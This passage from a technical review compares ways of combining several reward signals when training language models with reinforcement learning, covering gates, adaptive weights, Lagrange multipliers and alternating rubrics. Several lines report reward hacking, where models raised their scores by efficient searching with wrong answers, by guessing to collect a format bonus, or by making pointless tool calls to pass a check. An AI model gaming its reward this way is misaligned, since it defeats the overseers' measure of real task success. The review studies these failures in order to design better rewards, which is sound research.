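*AdvancedIF* does make that comparison. It reports the prompt-level accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick when trained with an all-or-nothing reward, with the fraction of criteria met, and with an equal mixture of the two.

| Reward | Complex single prompts | Instructions carried across turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
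| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 as printed |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the fraction reward scored 8 points higher on instructions carried across turns. The printed average for the mixture is probably a mistake, since its three scores average 52.8. An average of 52.8 would put the mixture below both of the rewards it combines, which suggests that differences of a few points here could be chance.

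*AdvancedIF* suggests that partial credit adds noise because the verifier sometimes misjudges a criterion, but these errors also hurt the strict reward. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response to seven criteria gets the strict reward only about 70% of the time. The more likely reason for the strict reward's better average is that it targets exactly what the benchmark measures.

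Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI got the opposite result in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026). They trained three models on questions about images and three on HealthBench, and averaged three runs for each setting. The all-or-nothing reward had almost no effect, and partial credit did better even on the share of prompts for which a model met every required criterion, which all-or-nothing rewards directly. On the image questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's share was 14.7% before training, 14.6% after training with all-or-nothing, and 17.9% after training with a weighted sum. With all-or-nothing, no other model's share changed by more than 0.2 points.

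The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on how often the model succeeds at the start of training. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts. Qwen3-VL-4B did so on 15% of prompts, which averaged 8.4 criteria each, and probably succeeded mostly on the easy ones. The text models started at 2% to 4% on HealthBench. Success also falls quickly as constraints are added. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), an untrained model met every constraint on fewer than 10% of four-constraint prompts.

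Zhang and colleagues address the sparse reward by changing the instruction. They take selected failed responses and delete the constraints each one missed, so that the response succeeds at the shorter instruction. The notice y1, for example, meets every constraint in a request for a short notice that states the deadline. The model then has a success to learn from, and the reward still requires a response to meet every constraint in its instruction.

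### Why a smaller weight doesn't make a constraint secondary

Reducing the weight of a less important constraint may not be enough to give the others priority. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had barely any effect. They attribute this to length being the easier goal, which the models learned to meet early in training while correctness dropped.

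They then tried a gate, under which a response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. The four possible outcomes show why this is different from a small weight:

| Response | Equal weights | Weight of 0.5 on length | Length gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

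If the length reward has any positive weight, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one. On a hard problem, every answer in the group may be wrong, and then the model learns only to be brief. Reducing the weight doesn't help in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the weight. If the length reward counts only when the answer is correct, all the wrong answers score zero and the group has no effect.

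The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, the competition exam, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate left the model more accurate than before training. Looser control of length may explain some of its gain over ungated GDPO, but it can't explain all of it, because gated GRPO produced more than twice as many overlong responses and was still less accurate. On the other four benchmarks, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points and never improved GRPO's. The gate helped most on the hardest problems, where wrong answers are common.

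Weights became more useful once the gate was in place. Lowering the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong responses, as expected.

Weights can also fail because of how a judge scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". For criterion $k$, they define the gain $\Delta_k$ as the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ has a real influence of $w_k\Delta_k$. For example, if average scores differ by 20 points between notices with and without a deadline, but by only 5 between friendly and unfriendly ones, equal weights make the deadline count four times as much as tone.

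Equalising the gains made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B as the judge. They used the true labels to equalise the gains of the raw scores, and the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain amplifies the noise in that criterion's scores, as per-channel normalisation can. Fan and colleagues' own method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

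### Gating on a correct answer

Before the failed experiments with separate channels, Verma trained the search agent on a weighted sum of its five scores. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The model could raise its score by searching efficiently and staying close to the retrieved text, even when its answer was wrong.

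The replacement that Verma recommends puts the scores for behavior behind a gate:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,b$$

Here $F$ measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term $b$ is the score for using the retrieved text, minus the penalties for cost, redundant searches and malformed actions. None of $b$ counts when $F$ is 0, 31% of it counts when $F$ is 0.5, and 73% counts when the answer is exactly right.

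With this smooth gate, unlike a yes/no one, a partly correct answer still gets some reward for good behavior. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that isn't a good reason to use it with GRPO, which treats the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it. A drawback is that the gate also scales the penalties, so an entirely wrong answer is penalized no more for twenty redundant searches than for one.

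The evidence for this gate is thin. Verma reports that the ungated version kept training but did worse, and that a run rewarded only for $F$ collapsed, but the summary of these ablations includes no scores. Two later evaluations of the best gated model, both with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained gap is larger than the drop in accuracy that prompted the gate.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compare a hard gate, a soft gate and a plain weighted sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical proofs, with a judge scoring both correctness and the quality of the reasoning. Under the hard gate, a correct proof earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning, and a wrong one earned nothing. The hard gate reached an accuracy of 45.65%, compared with 41.30% for the soft gate, which let wrong proofs earn something, and 39.13% for the plain sum. They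 trained on 105 of their 151 problems, which leaves 46 for testing, so these scores correspond to 21, 19 and 18 problems solved. The more convincing figure is that, without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong proofs got at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning, which a plain sum would reward.

Other teams have gated the rewards for search agents. *SlimSearcher* (2026) gives zero reward to any wrong answer, however efficient the search. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies a bonus for search effort by a correctness grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Chang and colleagues removed a bonus for correctly formatted answers after their model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They now require at least two successful tool calls before giving any positive reward. They acknowledge that a model could still pass this check by making two pointless calls and answering from memory.

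A gate can also act on the advantage instead of the reward. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train an agent to talk with simulated dementia patients. If a judge finds a safety violation, the whole conversation gets a fixed advantage of $-\lambda$, whatever else it achieved. The model can therefore still learn when every conversation in a group is unsafe, whereas a gate on the reward would give them all zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Song and colleagues state that an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one. By their formulas, a safe conversation's advantage can be as low as −5, so this is guaranteed only if $\lambda$ exceeds 5.

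### Weights that adapt during training

A weight can also change as the model learns. Tyagi and colleagues' main proposal, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the model's responses currently differ. Let $v_j$ be the variance of the judge's verdicts on criterion $j$ within a rollout group. POW3R compares its square root with the average for criteria in the same category, and turns the ratio into a factor:

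$$g_j = \sqrt{v_j + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat\alpha_j = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

The factor that POW3R applies starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way toward $\hat\alpha_j$ after each pass through the data. POW3R multiplies the weight that a person gave the criterion by this factor, then rescales the weights so that each category keeps the same share of the reward.

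The motivation for POW3R is that about half of the criteria give a new model nothing to learn from. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, every response in the group passed 17% to 26% of the criteria, and every response failed another 20% to 33%. Together, these criteria carried 45% to 51% of the weight. Less of the training signal is lost than these figures suggest, because a criterion that every response passes adds the same amount to every reward. Subtracting the group mean removes that amount, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale of what remains. POW3R therefore helps only if it changes the balance among the criteria that still vary. It does this by favoring criteria with an even split between passes and failures, and by moving the weight of the uninformative criteria to others in the same category.

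The table gives the share of test prompts for which a response met every required criterion or, for HealthBench, got a perfect score.

| Task and model | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 17.9% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| Images, Gemma3-4B | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
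| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| HealthBench, Gemma3-4B | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

On the image questions, a third to a half of the gain over the weighted sum came from giving the categories equal shares, which needs no adaptation. The HealthBench test has 500 prompts, so a 0.2-point difference is one prompt. POW3R still had the best average rubric score for all six models, and in the one setting with published timings it reached the same validation scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

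Other adaptive methods differ in which constraints they give more weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) summarizes one called DIVA, which uses the variance itself as the weight instead of human weights. *CompoWorld* (2026) uses the failure rate plus a constant, so the constraints that the model misses most often count most. *Focal Reward* (2026) also favors criteria with the most room for improvement. The table shows the weight a constraint would get in a group of eight responses, relative to a constraint that half of them meet. The POW3R row leaves out the blending and the limits, and the failure-rate row leaves out the constant.

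| Weighting | 1 of 8 meet it | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-channel normalisation | 1.51 | 1 | 1.51 |
| POW3R | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| DIVA | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Failure rate | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

POW3R and per-channel normalisation therefore have opposite effects. Rescaling put y1 ahead of y2 because few of the four notices state the deadline, whereas POW3R would put y2 slightly ahead because the notices split evenly on exclamation marks. Neither ranking reflects what the shop owner cares about. Favouring even splits is safer when a rare success may be a judge's mistake, but it slows learning on constraints that the model seldom meets.

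How well an adaptive method keeps the original priorities depends on how much it can change the weights. POW3R multiplies each weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, so it can change the ratio between two weights by a factor of at most 2.2. A criterion with a human weight of 3 could overtake one with a weight of 5, but a criterion with a weight of 2 couldn't. Fan and Yoon start from weights that rise over four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication. They then adjust the weights for groups of similar criteria according to how often the model fails them.

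*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious use, in training a model to read documents. In one run with fixed weights, the formatting score became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps, and the model got worse at tables. Normalising each score separately didn't solve the problem. The developers kept their hand-set weights and added a safeguard that removes up to 70% of a score's weight once responses no longer differ on it. They can exempt a score if the responses are alike because the model is stuck, since variance alone can't show whether every response meets a constraint or every response misses it.

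### How much feedback a gate costs

With adaptive weights, a response can still compensate for a missing deadline by meeting other constraints, so a strict priority needs a gate that counts those constraints only when the deadline is stated. How much the model can learn about punctuation then depends on how often it states the deadline, because a gated score can rank two notices by punctuation only if both do. If a quarter of notices state the deadline, the chance that a group contains at least two of them is 26% in groups of four, 63% in groups of eight and 94% in groups of 16.

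*PAPO* (2026) depends on group size in this way because it compares reasoning quality only among correct answers. With groups of four, fewer groups had two correct answers to compare, and late in training the share of zero advantages rose from 44% to 55%. With its usual settings, the method scored 15.8% on AIME 2024, versus 10.8% for a reward based only on the final answer.

A gate does the most harm when every response fails it. *ARBOR* (2026) instead scores the search strategy even when the answers are wrong. This gave responses different scores in 32% to 42% of the groups where all had received the same outcome reward, and the effect was largest where every answer was wrong. A correctness gate would remove that feedback. Different scores alone don't prove that the model learns something useful, though, since a noisy judge would also produce them.

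Whether to gate a secondary score probably depends on whether it measures progress toward the main goal. A better search query makes a correct answer more likely, so it deserves some credit even when the answer is wrong. Avoiding exclamation marks doesn't bring a notice closer to stating the refund deadline. The shop owner therefore loses little by gating that score, provided the model already states the deadline often enough to give each group something to compare.

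## Can each constraint be given a target rate to reach?

A gate puts one constraint ahead of another, but the shop owner may instead want at least 90% of notices to meet each constraint and, beyond that, the notices to be as friendly as possible. This is hard to specify with fixed weights because nobody knows in advance which weight on the deadline constraint will produce a 90% rate. In constrained optimisation, the developer sets the target rates, and the training procedure keeps adjusting the weights to reach them.

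### How a multiplier works

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average friendliness of the notices that policy $\pi$ writes, $p_k(\pi)$ the share of them that meet constraint $k$, and $\tau_k$ the target for that share. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_k(\pi) \ge \tau_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

The standard approach gives each constraint a *multiplier* $\lambda_k \ge 0$ and puts everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

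$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k\big(p_k(\pi) - \tau_k\big)$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes the multipliers to lower it. If the model misses target $k$, the bracket is negative, so a larger $\lambda_k$ lowers $L$. If the model exceeds the target, a smaller $\lambda_k$ does. In practice two updates alternate:

- *Policy update.* Hold the multipliers fixed and train the model on $r_0(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k c_k(y)$, where $r_0$ is the friendliness score.
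- *Multiplier update.* Measure the rates $\hat p_k$ in the latest responses and, with step size $\eta$, set $\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta(\tau_k - \hat p_k)\big)$.

The policy update uses an ordinary weighted sum. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this for a GRPO run with fixed multipliers, and such a run is scalar-reward training. Only the multiplier update needs separate channels.

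Here is one multiplier update for the four notices, with a target of 90%, starting multipliers of 1 and a step size of 0.1:

| Constraint | Rate | Shortfall | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 100 words | 75% | 15 points | 1.015 |
| B: states the refund deadline | 25% | 65 points | 1.065 |
| C: no exclamation mark | 50% | 40 points | 1.040 |

Leaving friendliness aside, y1 now scores 2.080 and y2 scores 2.055, so the two are no longer tied and y1, the notice with the deadline, ranks higher. Per-channel normalisation gave the same order because few notices state the deadline. Here y1 ranks higher because, of all the constraints, stating the deadline has the rate furthest from the shop owner's target.

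A multiplier accumulates past shortfalls, so it rises for as long as the model misses the target and can be slow to come down afterwards. With a 90% target, a model can fall short by up to 90 points but can exceed the target by at most 10. If half the notices meet a constraint for 100 steps, its multiplier rises by 4, and removing that increase takes 400 steps of perfect compliance.

The final multipliers are informative in themselves. As *CAPO* (2026) notes, under suitable conditions a constraint that the model meets with room to spare ends with a multiplier of zero, and a positive multiplier marks a target that is holding the main reward back. (*CAPO* uses multipliers to search for better system prompts, without training the model.)

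### From safety to instructions

In October 2023, two teams applied constrained reinforcement learning, an older method, to human feedback for language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, trained a scoring model for each, and maximised helpfulness while a multiplier held average harm below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

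Their comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is closer to a test of the multiplier. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 judged that they still improved the model less than the multiplier did. Annotators also agreed more often when they labeled helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%), which is evidence for separate scoring.

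Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used targets for another purpose, to keep reward model scores within the range where a higher score still means better text. They trained on several reward models at once and used multipliers to keep each score within its range. They found that correlations between the reward models considerably change where these ranges end, so a developer can't safely find the limits by testing one reward model at a time.

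Most follow-up work continued to focus on safety. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) covers several safety properties at once, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts the method to DPO. In the 2025 paper, the multiplier rose while the model's harm score was above the limit and fell once the score dropped below it. In 2026, two teams combined multipliers with GRPO and applied them to requirements such as output format and compliance with a system prompt.

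### Why one multiplier disturbs the others

GRPO complicates the policy update because it divides by the standard deviation of the weighted total, which depends on every multiplier. Girgis and colleagues call this shared-denominator coupling. Suppose the deadline's multiplier rises from 1 to 2 while the other two stay at 1. The standard deviation of the total rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the effective weights change as follows:

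| Constraint | Added first, all multipliers 1 | Added first, deadline's multiplier 2 | Rescaled first, deadline's multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: length | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B: deadline | 0.87 | 1.04 | 2 |
| C: no exclamation mark | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1 |

If GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, doubling the deadline's multiplier raises its weight by only 21% and cuts the weight of each of the other two constraints by 40%.

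Within a single group, A and C shrink by the same factor, so their weights relative to each other stay the same. Girgis and colleagues' description of this as a change in the relative weights of the other components is therefore wrong within a group, but the balance can shift across groups. A and C keep their full weight in a group where no notice states the deadline, so their balance over a whole batch depends on which groups each of them varies in.

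Their method, Constrained GRPO, rescales each channel within the group before applying the multipliers. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add to 1, so raising one still lowers the rest, but by a predictable amount. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaled update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also remove the shared denominator, but they didn't test that.

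The first comparison of the two orders used a small simulated world, where an agent had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid with a limit of 1% each on stepping onto lava and running low on battery. When the rewards were added first, both violation rates fell to almost zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When the channels were rescaled first, violation rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and results varied less across five random seeds.

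The extra caution that brought violations to zero rather than 1% made the agent less successful at reaching the goal. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of 0.01 on lava was enough to nearly eliminate lava violations when the rewards were added before dividing by the standard deviation. The division probably explains this, because it cancels the weight in any group where only lava varies, as it did for small weights on length.

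### Driving and arithmetic

The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from recorded driving. Girgis and colleagues set targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark multiplies the score for these qualities by the results of several safety checks, so one violation reduces the overall score for that scene to zero.

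| Training | Stays on drivable area, real scenes | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond recorded driving | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, equal weights, added first | 62.5% | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, hand-set weights, rescaled first | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
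| Constrained GRPO, rescaled first | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO on the overall score | 73.1% | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| PPO with multipliers | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the multiplicative score made the model worse on that same score. The targets did better with both GRPO and PPO, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. Girgis and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of signal whenever a response violates any check. Successes weren't rare overall, since the starting model stayed on the drivable area in 79% of the real scenes. But the product gives no signal in scenes where every attempt fails, and those are presumably the ones the model most needed to learn from.

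With equal weights, the model made more progress along its route but left the drivable area more often. Constrained GRPO kept it in the drivable area more often, while progress fell slightly, from 0.836 to 0.796. The order of adding and rescaling the rewards also affected control. When the rewards were added first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target throughout training. When the channels were rescaled first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. But neither version reached 99% compliance on the test scenes.

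The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Girgis and colleagues mainly rewarded short answers and set targets for correctness, format and giving an integer. They compared the result with GDPO, which rescales channels but has no targets, and with PPO-Lagrangian, the PPO version of the multiplier method. Each cell shows the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

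| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.629, 297 tokens | 0.770, 330 | 0.768, 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 0.640, 247 | 0.751, 335 | 0.731, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, rescaled first | 0.712, 293 | 0.802, 350 | 0.887, 257 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604, 347 | 0.642, 753 | 0.891, 328 |

Constrained GRPO's largest accuracy gain over GDPO, 12 points at 7 billion parameters, is the hardest to interpret because GDPO's answers were half as long, and a higher weight on correctness might have closed much of the gap. Constrained GRPO was also 8 points more accurate on the smallest model, and this result is more convincing because the two methods' answers were nearly equal in length. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate on the largest model, but it needs a learned value model.

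The correctness targets were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. Constrained GRPO met them on the training problems but scored 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% on the test problems. A multiplier depends only on the rate measured during training, so it stops pushing the model to improve once the model meets the target on the training problems. Measuring the rates on held-out prompts would be an obvious remedy, but it would require extra sampling.

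### The system prompt as a constraint

Chatbots often get instructions from both a developer, who writes a *system prompt* with standing rules, and a user, whose request may conflict with those rules. In an example from *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt tells a grammar tutor to reply only with questions, but a student asks for the eight parts of speech. *HIPO* treats compliance with the system prompt as the constraint and usefulness to the user as the main reward.

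HIPO uses a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, to score each response from 0 to 1 for compliance and for usefulness, in separate calls so that one score doesn't affect the other. It rescales both scores within a group of four responses, applies a multiplier to compliance, and adds them. The multiplier starts at 2 and rises while a running average of compliance is below 0.7. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts and tested on 200, half of them conflicting.

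The table gives compliance and then usefulness on the conflicting pairs.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.35 |
| Imitating example responses | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.38 |
| Compliance reward only | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.85 / 0.21 |
| Usefulness reward only | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
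| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

The model trained with HIPO almost exactly matched its target rate and was far more useful than the model trained only to comply. The training also carried over to a system prompt that told Qwen3-1.7B to refuse harmful requests. With that prompt, one set of jailbreak attempts succeeded 22.6% of the time after HIPO, compared with 30.6% before. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 7.6% to 8.6%, whereas imitation training raised them to 28.1%.

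A model that meets the target according to one judge may miss it according to another. Over the whole test set, DeepSeek gave the HIPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B an average compliance score of 0.71, while GPT-4o gave it 0.69, Qwen-Plus 0.58 and Claude 0.49. Some judges are stricter, but Claude also scored the model trained by imitation higher than the HIPO-trained one, at 0.53. Reaching a target of 0.7 on one judge's scale therefore doesn't mean that 70% of responses comply.

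Chen and colleagues also report that the multiplier fell to zero late in training, and they conclude that the model had learned to comply without a penalty. The run rewarded only for usefulness gives reason to doubt this, because its compliance rate ended at about 0.5. A model trained for long enough with a zero multiplier would likewise probably drift below the target until the multiplier rose again.

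Chen and colleagues also don't train a baseline with fixed weights. They argue that a weighted sum can't give the system prompt priority, but without that baseline, their results don't show that an adaptive multiplier beats a well-chosen constant.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compare multipliers with a plain weighted sum and seven other methods. They trained small models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the multiplier method finished at about 44% accuracy and the weighted sum at about 36%. Lu and Jiang's own method reached 42%, but the multiplier method's responses were three to four times as long. With Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted sum was the only method that lost accuracy while the other scores improved. The multiplier method had the same problem with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where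 its accuracy ended at least 10 points below its peak.

### Targets that conflict or can't be reached

Suppose the shop's lawyer insists on a 120-word statement in every notice, and the 100-word limit stays. No notice can meet both constraints, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100%. If each target is 90%, the combined shortfall is at least 80 percentage points. With a step size of 0.1, the two multipliers together grow by at least 0.08 per step. After 1,000 steps they exceed 80, while friendliness still has a weight of 1.

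Constrained GRPO's weights can't grow without limit like this because they add up to 1, but the main reward can still end up with almost no weight. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this problem for agents with many constraints, and suggests giving success on the main task its own target. It also mentions turning a constraint into a soft preference if the agent still can't meet it after a set time. Girgis and colleagues warn that one unreachable target can stall progress on all the others, so they chose lower correctness targets for smaller models. With their method, the developer chooses targets instead of weights. A target is easier to explain to a shop owner, but the developer still has to know roughly what the model can do.

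Training may also swing back and forth when the model can reach the targets only by compromising between constraints. Suppose policy P always meets constraint A and never B, policy Q always meets B and never A, and each constraint has a target of 50%. An even mixture of P and Q meets both targets. But whenever A's multiplier is larger, the policy update favours P, and B's multiplier then grows until the update favours Q. Both rates may average 50% over the run even though no saved version of the model meets both targets.

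*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that alternating updates can be slow and sensitive to the relative sizes of the two steps. HIPO's running average is one way to steady the updates. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) looks for updates under which the final model converges, which matters when only that model will be deployed.

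### What an average leaves open

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless, but they limited average harm instead because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every possible response. When harm is scored by degree, responses below the limit can offset one well above it. If nine responses each score 1 point below the limit and the tenth scores 9 points above it, the average is exactly at the limit.

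*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for what happens when very safe responses offset unsafe ones in an average. In its experiments, models that already met the average limit kept producing many unsafe responses, and further training on the average didn't fix the problem. It proposes applying the constraint to each pair of prompt and response to prevent this offsetting.

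Yes/no constraints prevent this kind of compensation, because a notice gets no extra credit for being well under the word limit. But a 90% target still permits one failure in ten, and those failures could be concentrated in one kind of notice. For example, the model could fail the refund deadline constraint in every notice about sale items and meet it in all the others. Meeting each target separately also doesn't ensure that most notices meet every constraint. If three constraints are each met in 90% of notices, as few as 70% of notices could meet all three, and with ten constraints it's possible that no notice meets all ten.

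Stronger guarantees exist, but they also tend to cover the average rather than each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit. It adds a probabilistic guarantee that average harm is acceptable, which doesn't extend to any particular response. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the total violation over a training run and says that this doesn't make any single episode safe.

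Chen and colleagues list the same limitation for HIPO and suggest adding controls that act while the model writes. For the word limit, the shop could count the words in each notice before sending it. The refund deadline is harder to check if any clear wording is acceptable, because the check would then depend on a judge that sometimes passes notices that don't state a deadline.

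## Can constraints be trained one at a time?

The methods described so far train on all the constraints together. A developer could instead train on the refund deadline for a while, then punctuation, then length, without weighing one score against another. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on HealthBench's medical conversations in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*.

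### One class of criteria per stage

Each HealthBench prompt has its own rubric, so there is no fixed list of criteria to rotate through. Lan and colleagues therefore sort the criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In a stage devoted to class $C_m$, the reward is the weighted share of that class's criteria that the response meets:

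$$r_m(y) = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k c_k(y)}{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k}$$

In each stage, GRPO makes one pass through 4,000 training prompts and computes its advantages from $r_m$ alone. The baseline gets the same number of updates but trains on the weighted average of all the criteria. The table gives scores on 1,000 test prompts, averaged over five random seeds.

| Qwen3 model | Weighted average | One class at a time | Seconds per step |
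|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 against 90 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 against 120 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 against 140 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 against 180 |

Alternation also beat the baseline by 0.012 to 0.023 with a Llama model, a Mistral model and two other training algorithms. It still did better, though by less, when a language model sorted the criteria into classes in place of the experts' labels.

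Lan and colleagues report their standard errors inconsistently, so it's hard to tell how far these gains exceed chance. They give a range of about 0.08 to 0.18 "points", then give errors of 0.08 for the smallest model and 1.67 for the largest. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error of 1.67. If a point is a hundredth of the scale and 1.67 is a slip for 0.167, every gain is many times its error. If 1.67 hundredths is correct, the gain of 2.6 hundredths at 14 billion parameters is about the size of the error in the difference. If the errors are on the same scale as the scores, even 0.08 is four times the smallest model's gain. The first reading seems likeliest because the errors for the other models and algorithms are all between 0.08 and 0.13, but only the scores for each seed could confirm it.

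The comparison also changes how many criteria the judge reads at once, as well as how the rewards are combined. In each stage the judge reads only one class of criteria, which is why the steps take about half as long. The shorter list may also make its verdicts more accurate. Lan and colleagues didn't run the baseline needed to separate the two effects, which would score the five classes in separate calls and then average the scores.

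In a side experiment, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model with weaker judges, then had Qwen3-32B grade it as well. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored alternation slightly lower than the weighted average (0.84 against 0.85), but Qwen3-32B scored it higher (0.66 against 0.63). The same reversal appeared with judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters. This suggests that alternation exploits the judge's errors less, perhaps because the target keeps changing. The main results can't show this, because Qwen3-32B was both the training judge and the evaluator.

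### What survives of the variance argument

Lan and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem about variance. Suppose all $M$ classes have the same reward variance $\sigma^2$, every correlation between two classes is below some $\rho < 1$, and class $m$ carries a share $\beta_m$ of the total weight. The variance of the weighted average $R$ then satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) < \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Big) < \sigma^2$$

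The proof expands the variance of a sum into variance terms, which contribute $\sigma^2\sum_m\beta_m^2$, and covariance terms, which contribute less than $\rho\sigma^2(1-\sum_m\beta_m^2)$. With five equal classes and $\rho = 0.5$, the average has less than 60% of the variance of a single class.

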